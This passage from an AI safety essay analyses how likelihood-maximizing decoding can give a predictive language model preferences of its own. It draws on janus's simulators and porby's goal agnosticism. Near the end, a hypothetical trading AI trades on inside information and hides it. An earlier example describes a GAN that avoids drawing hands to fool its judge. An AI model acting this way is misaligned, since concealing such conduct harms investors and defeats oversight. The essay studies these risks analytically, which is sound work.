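That answer concerns the predictor, and a decoder that maximizes the probability of the whole text can add a preference of its own. Suppose a model writes a daily market report, its forecast of calm or turmoil comes true once people read it, and the model gives both forecasts the same probability. Sampling produces each forecast half the time. A search that also covers the next day's report produces the forecast of calm every time, whether or not calm is the better outcome, because the report that follows a calm day is easier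 to predict.

### Judging actions directly or by their consequences

In an earlier essay, janus argues that predictive training scores each action directly, whereas training that rewards whole sequences of actions scores them by their consequences. Predictive training therefore gives a model no incentive to gain resources or influence, which are useful only for later results. The essay calls such models simulators. It compares the model to a set of physical laws, and the people or agents in its text to things that evolve under those laws.

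This is a claim about training, and it holds for fixed text whichever decoder someone uses later. But the comparison with physics also requires the text to be generated by sampling. A whole-text maximizer instead picks a single sequence, often a very atypical one, and chooses each token partly based on what comes after it, so the result is no longer a faithful simulation.

The essay includes an example from image generation that resembles steering toward predictable text. Generative adversarial networks train an image generator to fool a second network that tries to tell generated images from real ones. One such generator, trained on anime characters, always drew them in poses that hid their hands, which are difficult to draw. Since the second network judged only finished images, the generator could do well by avoiding hands. A predictor scored on existing images, by contrast, has to predict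 the hands whenever they appear.

A system is goal agnostic if a randomly sampled piece of its behaviour has a negligible chance of being a dangerously capable optimizer that resists correction, and if it cannot be described as having unconditional preferences about the outside world. According to porby, a broad predictor can meet both conditions because its only preferences concern how it maps inputs to outputs. It could still write as a destructive agent if a prompt called for one, but very few prompts would.

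A likelihood decoder arguably leaves the second part intact, since it ranks texts and not states of the world. The first part is more fragile because it relies on random sampling. Keeping the best of n samples can make any kind of behaviour at most n times as likely, whatever score is used to choose. If one answer in a million is dangerous, picking the best of 16 returns such an answer at most 16 times in a million. Greedy decoding and exact search have no such limit, and either can consistently return a text that sampling would almost never produce. So if a behaviour is rare under sampling, that is only weak evidence that it will be rare under a maximizing decoder.

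A commenter on the FAQ proposed a tree-search system as another example of goal agnosticism, in which the user would supply the scoring function. porby agreed that a version of this could qualify, but noted that a bad scoring function could produce bad results and that a system that searches over states of the world starts from a different default than a plain language model. Similarly, the choice of score changed the Trajectory Transformer from an imitator into a planner.

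porby argues that people won't simply attach a strong maximizer to every good predictor, because a strong maximizer with a badly specified target is useless as well as dangerous, and users will notice. The move away from wide beams partly supports this.

But the argument works only when the person who chooses the objective also suffers from its faults. Another commenter imagined a trading company that tells an AI system to maximize profits. If the system trades on inside information and hides it well, the company gains and other investors lose money. porby replied that such behaviour is not necessarily easy for a system to reach, and that less severe failures would probably come first and make companies more careful. Anyone can see at once that an empty translation is a failure, but the owner of a system that scores well on the wrong objective may not notice that anything is wrong.
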